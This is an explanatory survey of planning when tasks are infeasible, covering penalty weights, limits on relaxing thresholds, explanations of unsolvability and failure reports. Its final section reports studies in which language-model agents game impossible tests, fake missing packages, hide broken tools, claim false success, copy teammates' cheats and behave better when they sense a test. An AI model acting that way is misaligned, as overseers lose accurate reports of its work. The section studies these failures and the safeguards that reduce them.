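Engineers often turn a requirement into a penalty, so that the planner minimises its usual objective plus a penalty for each violation. The planner can then always return a plan, even when the original problem is infeasible.

Suppose the delivery robot's planner minimises the average charge used on delivery attempts plus 10 times any shortfall below the 0.999 reliability threshold. With 5 units, two lift attempts score 2.2 + 10 × 0.009 = 2.29, and the lift followed by the ramp scores 2.34. The planner therefore chooses two lift attempts, the less reliable policy, as it did with the earlier penalty for failure. It also doesn't report that the threshold is infeasible.

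With 6 units, the robot can try the lift three times and meet the threshold, for a score of 2.22. Someone who saw only the scores 2.29 and 2.22 could not tell that the plan scoring 2.29 misses the requirement. Raising the penalty weight from 10 to 100 makes the planner choose the lift and then the ramp, but that plan's success probability is only 0.995, and the planner still gives no warning.

The constrained version of the same problem minimises the charge used, subject to a success probability of at least 0.999. With 5 units, a correct solver reports that this is infeasible. That result is more informative, but it leaves the robot without an action. A sensible design solves the constrained problem first and allows violations only if that fails. It then reports the size of each violation separately from the total score.

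Weights are also difficult to choose because, as Halder and colleagues note, suitable values vary greatly between situations and people easily misinterpret them. Even a very large weight does not prohibit a violation, since the optimiser would still pick an option if every option carried an extremely large cost. Lahijanian and Kwiatkowska give the example of a household robot that has to take dishes to the kitchen without passing through the bedroom. The direct route works with probability 0.6, and the route through the bedroom always works. They give entering the bedroom a cost of 1 and worse violations, such as breaking the dishes, extremely large costs, which prevent those violations because lower-cost options exist.

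Their method leaves the choice between the routes to the user. It computes a Pareto front, the set of best trade-offs between the cost of violations and the probability of success, and the user picks one of them.

### Who may relax what

Some decisions can't wait for a person. An underwater vehicle may be out of contact when its battery runs low, and the robotaxis caught in San Francisco's July 2026 gridlock were in an area where many people had lost mobile phone service. People are also poor at judging risk in large problems, as Yu and colleagues point out, so a person approving a new risk limit within seconds may not improve the decision.

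But a threshold doesn't constrain a system that can lower it. If the delivery robot replaces θ with P\*(s₀) whenever θ is infeasible, it will accept any task that has some chance of success, however small.

This can happen through a series of small concessions. The robot first accepts 0.995 instead of 0.999. A van then blocks the ramp, and it accepts 0.99. The lift deteriorates until it works only 85% of the time, and the robot accepts 0.9775. No single step lowers the threshold by more than 0.0125, but the robot now accepts more than 22 failures per 1,000 deliveries instead of 1.

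A lower limit set in advance prevents this. If the owner allows the robot to go down to 0.99 but no further, it can accept the first two concessions and must refuse the third. In effect, 0.99 becomes the threshold and 0.999 a preference, so the owner should choose the lower limit as carefully as any other safety requirement.

The published designs differ in which requirements they allow to change. Harris and colleagues let the vehicle drop datasets but not change its minimum success probability. Yu and colleagues mark which time limits the program may loosen and use a yes-or-no setting to control whether it may propose a higher risk limit. The vineyard system described earlier responds when its required success probability changes, but it doesn't choose the new value.

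Halder and colleagues add an approval step. Their planner first looks for a manoeuvre that follows every rule, and a second program may try to repair one that doesn't. The car considers breaking a rule only if both fail, and either a safety operator or an automated verification system should then approve the manoeuvre. Without approval, the car carries out a fail-safe manoeuvre that at least avoids a collision.

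A human approver can become a bottleneck, as Waymo's remote staff did during the power cut. An automated one is faster, but somebody still has to decide what it may approve. That person should have authority over whatever is at stake. A parcel's owner can accept a higher chance of late delivery, but can't accept, on behalf of wheelchair users, a higher chance that a robot blocks their ramp.

### Waiting for a sixth unit of charge

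The delivery robot is in the lobby with 5 units of charge and a threshold of 0.999. It can either accept 0.995 or recharge first. Suppose the trip back from the bay uses 1 unit, like the trip there, and the battery is large enough. The robot reaches the bay with 4 units and must leave with 7 to return to the lobby with 6, so it needs to gain 3 units. If charging takes 10 minutes per unit, the parcel will be about half an hour late.

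Over 1,000 deliveries, waiting half an hour each time prevents 4 failures but adds 500 hours of delay. Waiting is worthwhile only if a failed delivery is more than 250 times as bad as a half-hour delay. That is unlikely for ordinary post but plausible for an irreplaceable medical sample, provided the sample stays usable during the delay.

Before the robot sets out, the owner can decide which requirement should give way. For ordinary post, the robot may accept a success probability as low as 0.99 but must log the concession. For medical samples, the threshold stays at 0.999, but the robot may spend up to an hour charging. If neither rule gives it an acceptable plan, it asks a person, and if nobody answers within 5 minutes, it returns to its bay with the parcel.

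Under these rules, the robot delivers ordinary post immediately with a success probability of 0.995, or 0.99 if the van blocks the ramp. If the lift's reliability then drops to 85% per attempt, the robot has to charge first. With 6 units, it can make three lift attempts, and the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.15³ ≈ 0.997.

A medical sample needs four attempts under the same conditions, because three do not reach 0.999. The robot must therefore be in the lobby with 8 units, which takes 50 minutes of charging, within the one-hour limit. If the sample could wait only 40 minutes, the robot would have to ask a person.

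## How can a system explain why no plan exists?

The delivery robot's 18-state certificate proves that it cannot get upstairs while the lift is out of order and a van is on the ramp. A building manager who reads it still has to work out that somebody should move the van. *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021) calls such certificates "not very satisfying as explanations". To decide what to do next, a person needs to know what is preventing a plan and what change would make one possible.

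### Excuses

A system can explain a failure by describing a small change that would have prevented it. Göbelbecker, Keller and colleagues (2010) call such a change an *excuse* in *Coming Up with Good Excuses*. They had worked on a household robot whose sensors often failed. If the camera missed an object on a table, the planner could not find a plan that needed the object, and the researchers wanted the robot to tell its user what was wrong.

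Formally, an excuse replaces the initial state with one from which a plan exists. It may add objects, such as a spare key, but may not remove any. It also may not change any fact that could contribute to the goal. Without that restriction, an initial state in which the goal is already achieved would always count as an excuse.

Göbelbecker and colleagues grade excuses as follows:

- An excuse is *acceptable* if no smaller selection of its changes would be enough.
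- An acceptable excuse is *good* if no better excuse explains it. One excuse is better than another if it would let the robot make the other's changes by itself, but not the other way round.
- A good excuse is *perfect* if it has the lowest cost, given a cost for each change.

When both of the delivery robot's routes are closed, "a plan would exist if the lift worked" and "a plan would exist if the ramp were clear" are both acceptable explanations. An explanation that requires both changes is not acceptable, because either one alone would make a plan possible.

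An excuse can be acceptable without being good. In one puzzle, a robot has to enter room 1, but the key to door 1 is locked in room 2, and the key to door 2 is locked in room 1. "If door 1 were unlocked" is an acceptable excuse, but the robot could unlock door 1 itself if door 2 were unlocked, so "if door 2 were unlocked" is better. The robot could also unlock door 2 if it had the key to door 2, and it could fetch that key if door 2 were unlocked. These last two excuses explain each other, so the definition makes an exception for such circles and counts both as good.

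The search for an excuse is itself a planning problem:

1. Add artificial actions to the model, each of which changes one fact or adds one object.
2. Allow them only before the first real action.
3. Make them so expensive that their cost always outweighs the cost of the real actions.
4. Find the cheapest plan. The artificial actions at its start are the excuse.

To limit the number of artificial actions, the program mostly includes changes that no real action could make, along with facts that depend on each other in a circle, like the keys. If the excuse still contains something the robot could have changed, the program looks for an excuse for that too.

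For their tests, Göbelbecker and colleagues deleted facts and objects from solvable competition problems until no plan existed. They allowed 30 minutes per run. A fast search that may miss the lowest-cost excuse found an excuse for 60 of the 68 problems, usually within seconds. A search that guarantees the lowest-cost excuse finished on only 29 of them. In one parcel-delivery problem, the fast search found an excuse with a cost of 5.5 in about a second, while the other search took 29 minutes to find one with a cost of 4.5. The fast search is usually the better choice when somebody is waiting for an answer.

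### One more unit of charge

Göbelbecker and colleagues left time and resources for later work, but their idea also applies to the robot in the lobby with 5 units of charge and a threshold of 0.999. Its best achievable probability is 0.995. With 6 units it would be 0.999, so the excuse is that the robot is one unit short.

For their method to find this excuse, its cost function would need to increase with the size of a change in a quantity. It currently depends only on which fact changes, so a battery with 500 units would be as good an excuse as one with 6. *Counterfactual Scenarios for Automated Planning* (2025) measures the distance between two initial states by the number of single edits, which has the same drawback if the model stores the charge as one fact.

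Other changes would also make the threshold feasible, if excuses may alter the probabilities of actions as well as the initial state:

| What changes | From | To at least |
|---|---|---|
| Charge in the lobby | 5 units | 6 units |
| Success rate of a lift attempt | 0.9 | about 0.969 |
| Success rate of a ramp attempt | 0.95 | 0.99 |

Each row changes a single number, but the model doesn't determine which change is smallest. A unit of charge and a percentage point of lift reliability can't be compared until someone puts a price on each. Charging the robot probably costs less than servicing the lift, but the building manager would be a better source for that than the planner.

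Excuses can also help the robot decide when to try again. *Counterfactual Reasoning in Automated Planning* (2026) describes work by Borrajo and Veloso in which a system identifies in advance the facts that would allow a better plan if they changed. The system monitors those facts while it carries out its current plan and re-plans when one changes. A robot with no plan could monitor its excuses in the same way and plan again when the van leaves the ramp, instead of repeating the same failed search every minute.

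### The first subgoal out of reach

An excuse may not be enough for someone who doesn't understand why the change is necessary. Sreedharan, Srivastava and colleagues proposed in *Why Can't You Do That HAL?* (2019) that the system name a subgoal that any plan must achieve but that it cannot reach. They chose subgoals because people tend to break long tasks into them.

An unsolvable problem has no plans from which to extract subgoals, so the method first simplifies the model until a plan exists. It does so by projection, the technique of dropping variables that planners also use to prove unsolvability. In the paper's example, a rover has to collect a rock sample and a soil sample and return to its starting point. The ground around the rock is too rough to cross, but the mission controller's map doesn't show this, and the controller asks why the rover doesn't just fetch the rock. The program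 answers in four steps:

1. It builds simplified models by leaving out facts that the controller may not know, such as which paths are passable and what the rover can carry.
2. It assumes that the controller has one of the simplified models in which a plan exists, and finds the cheapest set of facts that would make the task unsolvable in any of them. Here, those facts are which paths the rover can use.
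3. It takes a slightly simpler model that still has a plan and extracts its *landmarks*, which are conditions that every plan must satisfy at some point.
4. It tests the landmarks in order in the unsolvable model and reports the first one that the rover cannot reach.

Simplifying the model never removes a plan, so the simplified model's landmarks are also necessary in the full model. The controller learns that some paths are impassable and that the rover therefore can't get to the rock. For the delivery robot, the facts would be that the lift is out of order and a van is on the ramp. The first unreachable landmark would be the upper floor, which is the goal itself, so in such a small problem the subgoal adds nothing to the explanation.

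Sreedharan and colleagues asked people recruited online which explanations they preferred. Participants read a dialogue in which Alice asks Bob to send a package by plane. Bob can't, because the trucks don't have enough fuel to reach the airport, and he has to explain why.

In the first comparison, participants chose between the unreachable subgoal alone, the subgoal with an example of a failed plan, and three failed plans without the subgoal. Of 39 valid responses, 95% favoured one of the first two, which were shorter. In the second comparison, the third option was only one failed plan. About 75% of roughly 60 participants chose an explanation that included the subgoal.

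The second result is weaker than it looks. Two of the three options included the subgoal, so people choosing at random would have picked one of them 67% of the time. Chance alone would produce a share of 75% or more about one time in ten. The most popular option, with 44%, combined the subgoal with a failed plan. The study also measured only preference, not whether participants understood the problem better or would have made a better decision about what to do next.

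The method solved all 40 of its test problems within a 100-minute limit. Average times ranged from 8 seconds for stacking blocks to 34 minutes for rovers with too little energy. Sreedharan and colleagues also counted how many details of the model each explanation required the user to learn. The average was 6 for satellites, compared with 44 for the full model. It was 843 for a purchasing problem from the 2016 unsolvability competition, compared with 881, so the explanation was hardly shorter than a complete description. The method also requires that the problem already be known to be unsolvable.

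### Waypoints and batteries

*Exploring Inevitable Waypoints for Unsolvability Explanation in Hybrid Planning Problems* (Sarwar and Ray, 2025) extends the search for unreachable subgoals to hybrid systems, such as a robot whose battery drains continuously. The method searches for *waypoints*, places that every possible plan has to pass through.

In one example, a rover crosses a grid of 25 cells, some of them blocked, and has to collect two samples on its way to a base station. It starts with 10 units of charge and uses 1 unit in an ordinary cell, 2 where it takes a sample and 3 on a slope. The program first leaves the battery out of the model and lists every route up to a certain length. It then finds the longest sequence of cells that all these routes visit in the same order, which gives seven waypoints between the start and the base. It then puts the battery back into the model and checks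 whether the rover can reach each waypoint in turn. The rover can reach the first five but not the sixth.

The underlying cause is the slopes at the fourth and fifth waypoints, which use up the charge. Sarwar and Ray expect an engineer to work this out from the location of the failure. An excuse would instead give how much charge is missing, so the two kinds of explanation would work well together.

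The program took between 0.03 and 25 seconds on its test problems, but its memory use grew quickly. When Sarwar and Ray raised the maximum length of the rover's plan from 12 steps to 20, the number of routes rose from 3 to 34,361 and memory use from 7.5 to 472 megabytes.

The limit on plan length can also affect the explanation. In a warehouse with 36 cells, the program found six waypoints when plans could have up to 12 steps but only four when they could have up to 17, because a longer route could avoid the other two. In two other problems, the only waypoints were the start and the goal, so the explanation conveyed only that the goal was unreachable. Sarwar and Ray did not test their explanations on users.

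*Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (Sarwar, 2025) describes another method, which compares the user's model of the task with the system's and corrects the user's model where the difference explains the failure. It finds the relevant facts by looking for small groups of constraints that cannot all hold along a route. Sarwar also notes that a planner for hybrid systems may fail even though a plan exists, so a system that treats every failure as proof that the task is impossible will sometimes give a convincing but false explanation.

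### Instructions that clash

Sometimes no plan exists because of the instructions themselves. *Sorry Dave, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (Raman, Lignos and colleagues, 2013) presents a system that takes commands in ordinary English and either builds a controller guaranteed to carry them out or explains to the user why it can't.

In *Provably correct reactive control from natural language*, Lignos, Raman and colleagues give the example of a robot in a small hospital. A user tells the robot to keep its camera off in restricted areas, stay out of the lounge, begin in the hall and keep its camera on at all times. The hall is restricted, so the robot breaks a rule as soon as it starts.

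The system lists all four instructions as causes. It includes the one about the lounge, which may look irrelevant, because the lounge is next to the hall and unrestricted, so without that instruction the robot could go straight there with its camera on. The system also narrows the rule about restricted areas, which covers most of the hospital, to the parts about the halls.

In *Unsynthesizable Cores*, Raman and Kress-Gazit (2014) define a minimal explanation as a set of requirements that no controller can meet together, although one could if any single requirement were removed. Their most reliable method removes the requirements one at a time and checks whether a controller can meet the rest. A requirement stays out if the task is still impossible without it, and goes back in otherwise. The requirements left at the end are a minimal explanation.

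The result can depend on the order of the checks. Suppose the delivery robot has 5 units of charge and its owner sets these requirements:

- **A:** deliver with probability at least 0.995.
- **B:** get stuck on the ramp with probability at most 0.001.
- **C:** always end the run either delivered or back in the bay.

A conflicts with both B and C. If the program tries removing B first, it finds that A and C still conflict, so it leaves B out and reports A and C. If it tries removing C first, it reports A and B. An owner who sees only the second report might drop B and find that the robot still has no acceptable plan. The planning assistant in *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* avoids this by listing all the minimal conflicts among its goals. Here the list would show that the owner has to give up either A or both B and C.

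Raman and Kress-Gazit also have a faster method, which examines a fixed number of steps. In one example, the robot has to pass through a certain room to reach its goal, but it may not enter that room when it senses a person. With a limit of 8 steps or fewer, the method gives the building's layout as the reason no plan exists, because the robot needs more than 8 steps to reach the goal even when the room is empty. It identifies the rule about people only when the limit is 9 or more.

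Some instructions conflict only in certain situations. A robot told to follow a person and stay out of the kitchen can do both until that person walks into the kitchen. Lignos and colleagues explain such conflicts with a game in which the user steers the robot and the program controls everything around it. The program moves the person into the kitchen, and when the user tries to make the robot follow, it shows which instruction forbids the move. Their user study tested how well the system interpreted commands, but not whether the explanations helped.

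### Failures on the move

A barrier that proves a robot has no path to its goal, like those in *Scaling Motion Planning Infeasibility Proofs* (2024), can sometimes serve as an explanation. If the robot is round and moves on a flat floor, the barrier is a line on a map, and a manager can see that it runs through a van, for example. The barrier for an arm with six joints lies in a six-dimensional space, so nobody can usefully look at it.

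The proof can also guide the robot's next step. *An Incremental Sampling and Segmentation-Based Approach for Motion Planning Infeasibility* (2025) notes that a robot with no path has to find another way to do its task, often by moving the obstacles that block it.

People may also want an explanation while a plan is still running. Lignos and colleagues' robot keeps track of which instruction led to its current goal. If it takes a long detour to the kitchen because the user has banned it from the dining room, the user can ask what it is doing, and it replies that it is trying to visit the kitchen. The reply doesn't fully explain the detour, but it shows the user that the robot is still pursuing its goal.

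### Explanations that mislead

The smallest change that makes a plan possible may be a bad one. The hospital robot could start work if its user dropped the privacy rule, and the delivery robot could meet a higher threshold if its owner let it risk blocking the ramp. A system that always suggests the smallest change will repeatedly suggest that people remove their own safeguards. Designers can discourage this by penalizing such changes heavily, or prevent it by excluding them from the search, as Göbelbecker and colleagues do with changes to facts that contribute to the goal.

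Errors in the model also carry over to the explanation. If the lift actually works only 85% of the time, the delivery robot needs 8 units of charge to meet the 0.999 threshold. An owner who followed the advice to add one unit would have delayed the parcel and still missed the threshold.

People can sometimes spot these errors because the explanation is specific. Suppose a household robot reports that it could clear the table if there were a cup on it, and its user can see a cup there. The excuse is wrong about the table, but it shows the user that the fault is in the robot's vision, which a message of only "no plan found" would not do.

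### What to put in a failure report

A useful report gives the reader enough information to choose the next step without rerunning the planner. For the delivery robot with 5 units of charge and a threshold of 0.999, it could look like this:

| Part of the report | Entry |
|---|---|
| Case | Infeasible threshold: the robot can reach the goal, but not reliably enough |
| Evidence | Best achievable probability of 0.995, with a certificate; assumes success rates of 0.9 for the lift and 0.95 for the ramp |
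| Shortfall | 0.004, or 4 more failures per 1,000 deliveries than the owner allows |
| Options | Recharge and deliver about half an hour late; accept 0.995, if the owner agrees; ask a person to carry the parcel |
| Current safe state | Parked in the lobby, clear of the lift doors, with the parcel and 5 units of charge; the trip home takes 1 unit |

The evidence has to include the estimates because errors in some of them could reverse the verdict. The log of 100 lift attempts supports a success rate of up to 94.5%, but even at that rate the best achievable probability is 0.997, still below the threshold. The ramp estimate is less certain. If it comes from 20 attempts, the range extends to 99.1%, and 99% would make the threshold feasible. The owner might want to test the ramp before paying for a bigger battery.

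The entries depend on the case. If the goal is unreachable, the report should replace the numerical shortfall with the facts that would have to change, such as the van on the ramp. If requirements conflict, it should list every minimal conflict the system has found and state whether there may be others. If the planner ran out of time, the report should give the case as "unknown" and record which planner ran and for how long as the evidence. Its first option should then be a longer search or a different planner, and it should not list lowering the threshold as an option.

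If waiting uses charge, the report also needs an expiry time. A robot that uses 1 unit an hour while waiting has to leave the lobby within four hours to get home, and a manager who opens the report later needs to know how much of that time is left.

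## Do language-model agents admit that a task is impossible?

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model, such as GPT or Claude, chooses the actions. It may read a file, run a command or control a device, and it uses the result to choose the next action. A conventional planner's code returns "no plan found" when its search ends without a plan. A language-model agent usually has no equivalent step in its code, so the model has to recognise that a task is impossible and report it.

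Detecting that a task is impossible and reporting it are separate abilities. Suppose a language model runs the delivery robot on a day when the lift is out of order and a van is blocking the ramp. The model may keep sending the robot to the lift because it hasn't detected that no route is left. Or it may detect this but mark the parcel as delivered anyway. The second failure is worse for the recipient, because nobody will go looking for the parcel.

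### Recognising that no plan exists

To test whether agents recognize an impossible task, researchers need tasks that they know to be impossible. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues, 2026) gave language models 50 planning tasks in ordinary English. Each task had a formal model, hidden from the language models, which a program used to check every action. Ten of the tasks had no solution. In one of them, the researchers had removed the only truck in the city where parcels had to arrive.

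In some runs, the language model had to hand in a complete plan or answer "unsolvable". In others, it acted step by step and could inspect the situation at any time, but the run ended if it tried a forbidden action. The researchers combined four models with nine ways of prompting or organising them. In 360 runs on impossible tasks, the models recognised the impossibility 32 times (9%). Thirteen of the 32 were on a single task, in which a robot's grippers could never pick anything up. When the models acted step by step and missed the impossibility, about nine in ten runs ended with a forbidden action.

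The models wrongly claimed that no plan existed in only one of 1,440 runs on solvable tasks. Of their 33 claims of impossibility, 32 were correct, but they made such claims far too rarely. Skill at planning did not help much with recognising impossible tasks. When prompted to reason first, GPT-4o solved 31 of the 40 solvable tasks but recognised only 3 of the 10 impossible ones.

The four models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, all much older than today's best. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues chose models without training in long reasoning because the prompting methods they were testing were designed for such models. They cite an earlier test in which o1-preview, one of the first reasoning models, recognised 27% of unsolvable block-stacking problems as unsolvable. The 9% figure is therefore a poor guide to current systems.

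By April 2026, language models had become much better at planning. In *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026) gave Gemini 3 Pro puzzles in which it had to dig chosen blocks out of towers and stack them in a given order. It found the shortest possible plan for some puzzles with more than 100 chosen blocks. With more than about 25, the classical planner LAMA either failed or returned plans longer than necessary. But every puzzle had a solution, so the results don't show whether Gemini 3 Pro would notice an impossible one.

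In *Learning the Boundary of Solvability*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested reasoning models on 458 solvable and 441 unsolvable problems drawn from logic puzzles, mazes and competition mathematics. They made mazes unsolvable by blocking a junction that every route used, then confirmed by exhaustive search that no route was left. For the unsolvable maths problems, they had a language model build a contradiction into each one.

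| Model | Hard mazes solved | Impossible hard mazes recognised | Maths problems solved | Impossible maths problems recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 98% | 98% | 85% | 40% |
| GPT-5.1, low reasoning effort | 86% | 94% | 62% | 43% |
| Gemini 3 | 96% | 91% | 95% | 21% |

Across all the problem types, DeepSeek and Gemini 3 each recognised about 84% of the impossible problems and GPT-5.1 about 67%. The maze results matter most for planning, and they are far better than the older models' results. In maths, however, Gemini 3 was the best of the three at solving problems but the worst at noticing when one had no solution. Impossible mazes may be easier to recognise because a model can check a maze by trying every route, whereas a contradictory maths problem still yields a number if the model uses only some of its conditions.

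### Impossible or just too hard

When a model fails to solve a problem, the problem may be impossible or just beyond the model's ability, as with a planner that runs out of time. Peng and colleagues trained small language models to keep the two cases apart by rewarding them as follows:

- A correct solution earns 1 point, and so does calling an impossible problem unsolvable.
- A wrong solution to a solvable problem earns nothing.
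- Calling a solvable problem unsolvable costs half a point.
- A third answer, "beyond capacity", earns points if the model's success rate on that problem is below a target and loses points if it is above.

The half-point penalty is mild. If a problem has probability p of being impossible, answering "unsolvable" earns p − 0.5 × (1 − p) points on average, which is above zero whenever p is more than one third. An operator who has to send somebody to investigate every such claim might want a stricter standard. With a penalty of 4 points, the average score would be above zero only if p were more than four fifths.

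After this training, the small model Qwen3-4B recognised 87.5% of the impossible problems, up from 38.8%, and solved 69.4% of the solvable ones, up from 43.4%. Most of the test problems were the same types as the training problems. It recognised only 40% of the impossible maths problems, up from 15%.

The training worked only if it included impossible problems. Without them, the models did not learn to recognise impossibility, and adding the penalty made them stop declining problems altogether, even those they could not solve.

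### Tests that no honest agent can pass

A model that can recognise an impossible task may still pretend to have completed it. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measures how often this happens. It takes standard programming tasks, each with a written description and automatic tests, and alters the tests to contradict the description. For example, a task might ask for a function that recognises prime numbers, while one of its tests requires the function to reject 7, so correct code fails. The agent is told that the description takes priority and that it must not change the tests. An agent that passes every test has therefore broken its instructions, so the benchmark uses the pass rate as its cheating rate.

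GPT-5 cheated 76% of the time on tasks from real software projects with one expected result altered, and 2.9% of the time on short, self-contained exercises altered in the same way. These figures depend on the altered tests being impossible to satisfy. For the software projects, Zhong and colleagues ran the original correct solution against each altered test and threw out the test if the solution passed. They could not check the tests for the short exercises because they had no standard solutions for them.

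In another version, the tests contradicted each other as well as the description. On the short exercises, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time under loose instructions and 1% of the time when told to stop and explain any flawed test. On the software projects, stricter instructions reduced the rate only from 66% to 54%.

Zhong and colleagues reduced cheating more by letting agents submit a phrase that flagged the task for a person and ended the run. GPT-5's cheating rate on the software projects fell from 54% to 9%, and the rate for o3, another OpenAI model, fell from 49% to 12%. Claude Opus 4.1 improved much less.

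An agent can have a low cheating rate and still not admit that a task is impossible. It may use up its attempts without cheating, passing or telling anyone what was wrong.

### A package that the agent cannot get

*Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (Matter, 2026), a student project at Uppsala University, examines agents that install everything a piece of software needs and then run its tests. In each trial, the software required a package that the agent could not legitimately obtain, for example because it was on a company's private server. If the tests passed, the agent must have written a fake package or altered the tests.

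Matter first used an existing system, SetupX, with the language model Qwen3.5 Plus. In all 16 runs without a rule against fake packages, the agent faked the missing package. When the prompt included such a rule, the agent faked the package in 15 of 24 runs, reported that the setup was impossible in five, and ran out of steps in four.

The logs show that some agents noticed the conflict and went ahead anyway. One quoted the rule and noted that it should report a failure. It then described a fake package as "providing the missing dependency that the project requires" and wrote it.

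The 16 runs without a rule are weaker evidence of dishonesty, because programmers often write stand-ins for components they can't reach. Matter also graded the runs by whether the tests passed, not by what the agent wrote about its work, so an agent that built a stand-in and openly described it would have counted as a cheat.

Matter then built a simpler agent to find out which safeguards worked. The table shows how many of 16 runs ended with a faked package.

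| Safeguards | Qwen3.5 Plus | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | 16 |
| Tool for reporting problems | 16 | 16 |
| General policy against cheating | 16 | 16 |
| General policy and reporting tool | 16 | 5 |
| Policy that names fake packages | 14 | 3 |
| Policy that names fake packages, and reporting tool | 2 | 0 |
| Direct instruction not to fake packages, but to stop and explain | 3 | 0 |
| Direct instruction, and reporting tool that ends the run | 0 | 0 |

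The reporting tool had no effect by itself, because neither model ever used it. The general policy mentioned fake data but not fake packages, and Qwen kept faking packages until the policy mentioned them too.

Qwen's runs with the direct instruction show that an agent can obey a rule without admitting that the task is impossible. Qwen faked the package in 3 of the 16 runs and kept working until the 60-step limit in the other 13. When it could file a report that ended the run, it did so in 15 of 16 runs and reached the step limit in the other.

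This combination did not transfer easily to existing systems. In Repo2Run, Qwen still faked the package in all 16 runs when the reporting option was an ordinary text command, and in 13 runs when it was a built-in tool like the agent's other actions. Qwen stopped faking the package only after Matter replaced Repo2Run's main prompt, which stressed passing the tests, and removed a reminder that repeated this message after every step. In SetupX, the number of runs with a faked package fell from 15 to 7 with the text command and to zero with the built-in tool. Matter tested only one model and two missing packages, so other systems may need different changes.

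### Noticing a fault without reporting it

Gomez (2026), in *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?*, compared how often newer models noticed a defect with how often they reported it. Eight models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, worked on nine solvable programming problems with faulty tests, which rejected some correct programs or contained wrong answers. In 1,800 runs, the agents raised a concern about the tests 797 times in their visible reasoning or code comments, but only 213 times in the answers they submitted.

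Gomez counted a run as cheating if the agent wrote in a ready-made answer or edited the tests. Without safeguards, agents cheated in 23.6% of runs. A tool for reporting faults reduced this to 15.0%, a written policy to 9.7%, and the two together to 5.3%. A single sentence in the prompt reduced it only to 16.9%. With both the tool and the policy, only two of the eight models, both Gemini, still cheated.

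The tool gave agents a way to report a fault, but its instructions also told them that reporting one was always better than gaming the tests. Some of the tool's effect may have come from that instruction.

Agents also have trouble stopping at the right time. Gomez summarises a study by Luo and colleagues that tested 13 models on tasks they could not resolve. On average, most of the models stopped in fewer than half of the cases where they should have.

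### Hiding a broken tool

Agents can also fail to report problems unrelated to tests. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, gave 11 models 200 tasks, such as answering a question from an attached file, and introduced ordinary faults. When the file-reading tools were broken, the share of answers that did not mention the problem ranged from 27.5% for GPT-4.1 to 97.5% for Kimi K2. When the task was to download a document that did not exist, some agents wrote a file themselves and presented it as the download.

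Guo and colleagues counted an agent as honest if it disclosed that it was guessing. Many tasks required a fixed format, such as multiple choice. An agent that may answer only with a letter cannot also report that a file would not open. Strict formats made concealment more common.

In such tests, it can be unclear whether an agent concealed a failure or didn't notice it. To separate the two, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Failure-Transparent Agents*, gave models 100 tasks that each included a record of a tool that had already failed. The model only had to write a reply to the user. Six models wrote 3,600 replies under three sets of instructions, and people graded every reply.

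| Instructions | Replies that claimed a false success | Useful replies |
|---|---|---|
| Be accurate and helpful | 22.8% | 74.9% |
| Also disclose failures and claim nothing without evidence | 9.3% | 89.2% |
| Fill in four fields: status, evidence, limitation and next action | 0.8% | 98.8% |

The four fields contain much the same information as the delivery robot's failure report in the previous section. They seem to work well for language models, although the experiment does not show which part of the form was responsible.

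The false claims were concentrated in a few kinds of task. Among the first three models tested, the rate of false claims under the basic instructions was 85% when the user demanded a choice between given answers and close to zero when the request was neutral. These tasks also differed in other ways, so pressure from the user may not explain the whole gap.

### What the other agents do

Agents increasingly work in teams and can see one another's results. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. The design and predictions of each experiment were fixed in advance, and the tasks came from ImpossibleBench. Every agent had instructions not to bypass the tests, and to write "ABORT" and explain why if it could not complete the task as specified.

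When agents based on GPT-5.6 Luna worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, 33% cheated in the first round, before they had any teammates' work to look at. Vaid traced the difference to one sentence in the team instructions, which said that the system accepted code that passed the visible tests. In later rounds, 94% of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat listed as accepted in the shared record also cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

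Rejecting a cheat did not always stop other agents from copying it. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them cheated. Warnings from honest teammates worked better. When a team had one cheater and its work was not labeled, 61 of 80 agents cheated. One warning reduced this to 12 agents, and a second reduced it to 2. But when the record showed the cheat as accepted, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning.

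These results may partly reflect the lack of any other example to follow. Correct code always failed the faulty test, so the only passing code the agents could see was a teammate's cheat.

By contrast, Claude Opus 5.5, a recent model, never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 runs in which it could see an accepted cheat. Zhang (2026), in *The Troy Moment*, also found that GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.8 Flash nearly always left the protected tests alone when a task was impossible. Whether Claude Fable 5.1 referred the problem to a person or just stopped depended largely on the wording of the instructions. Just stopping keeps the agent within its rules, but someone still has to find out what went wrong.

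### Do artificial tasks exaggerate the problem?

Researchers design these experiments to provoke cheating, so the rates do not measure how often agents cheat in ordinary work. Gomez, for example, screened 14 models and dropped six because they cheated too rarely to be worth studying. The rates also apply only to tasks that an agent cannot complete honestly or whose tests are faulty, and most real tasks are not like that.

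Suppose 20 of an agent's 1,000 tasks are impossible. The agent completes 900 of the other 980, admits failure on the remaining 80, and fakes success on half of the impossible ones. Only 10 of its 910 reported successes are fake, or about 1.1%. That sounds much less alarming than a cheating rate of 50%, but fakes this rare are hard to catch. A manager who checks 50 reported successes at random has a better than even chance of finding none.

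Artificial tasks can also make agents look better than they are if a model detects that it is being tested and behaves better as a result. Matter made the trial projects more realistic after one agent remarked that a project looked like a test setup.

Some of the evidence comes from accidental faults, such as the faulty tests in Gomez's experiment, which were mistakes in an existing benchmark. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has observed models trying to cheat in its capability evaluations. It found no clear relationship between capability and cheating, and concluded that a model's training strongly influences whether it cheats.

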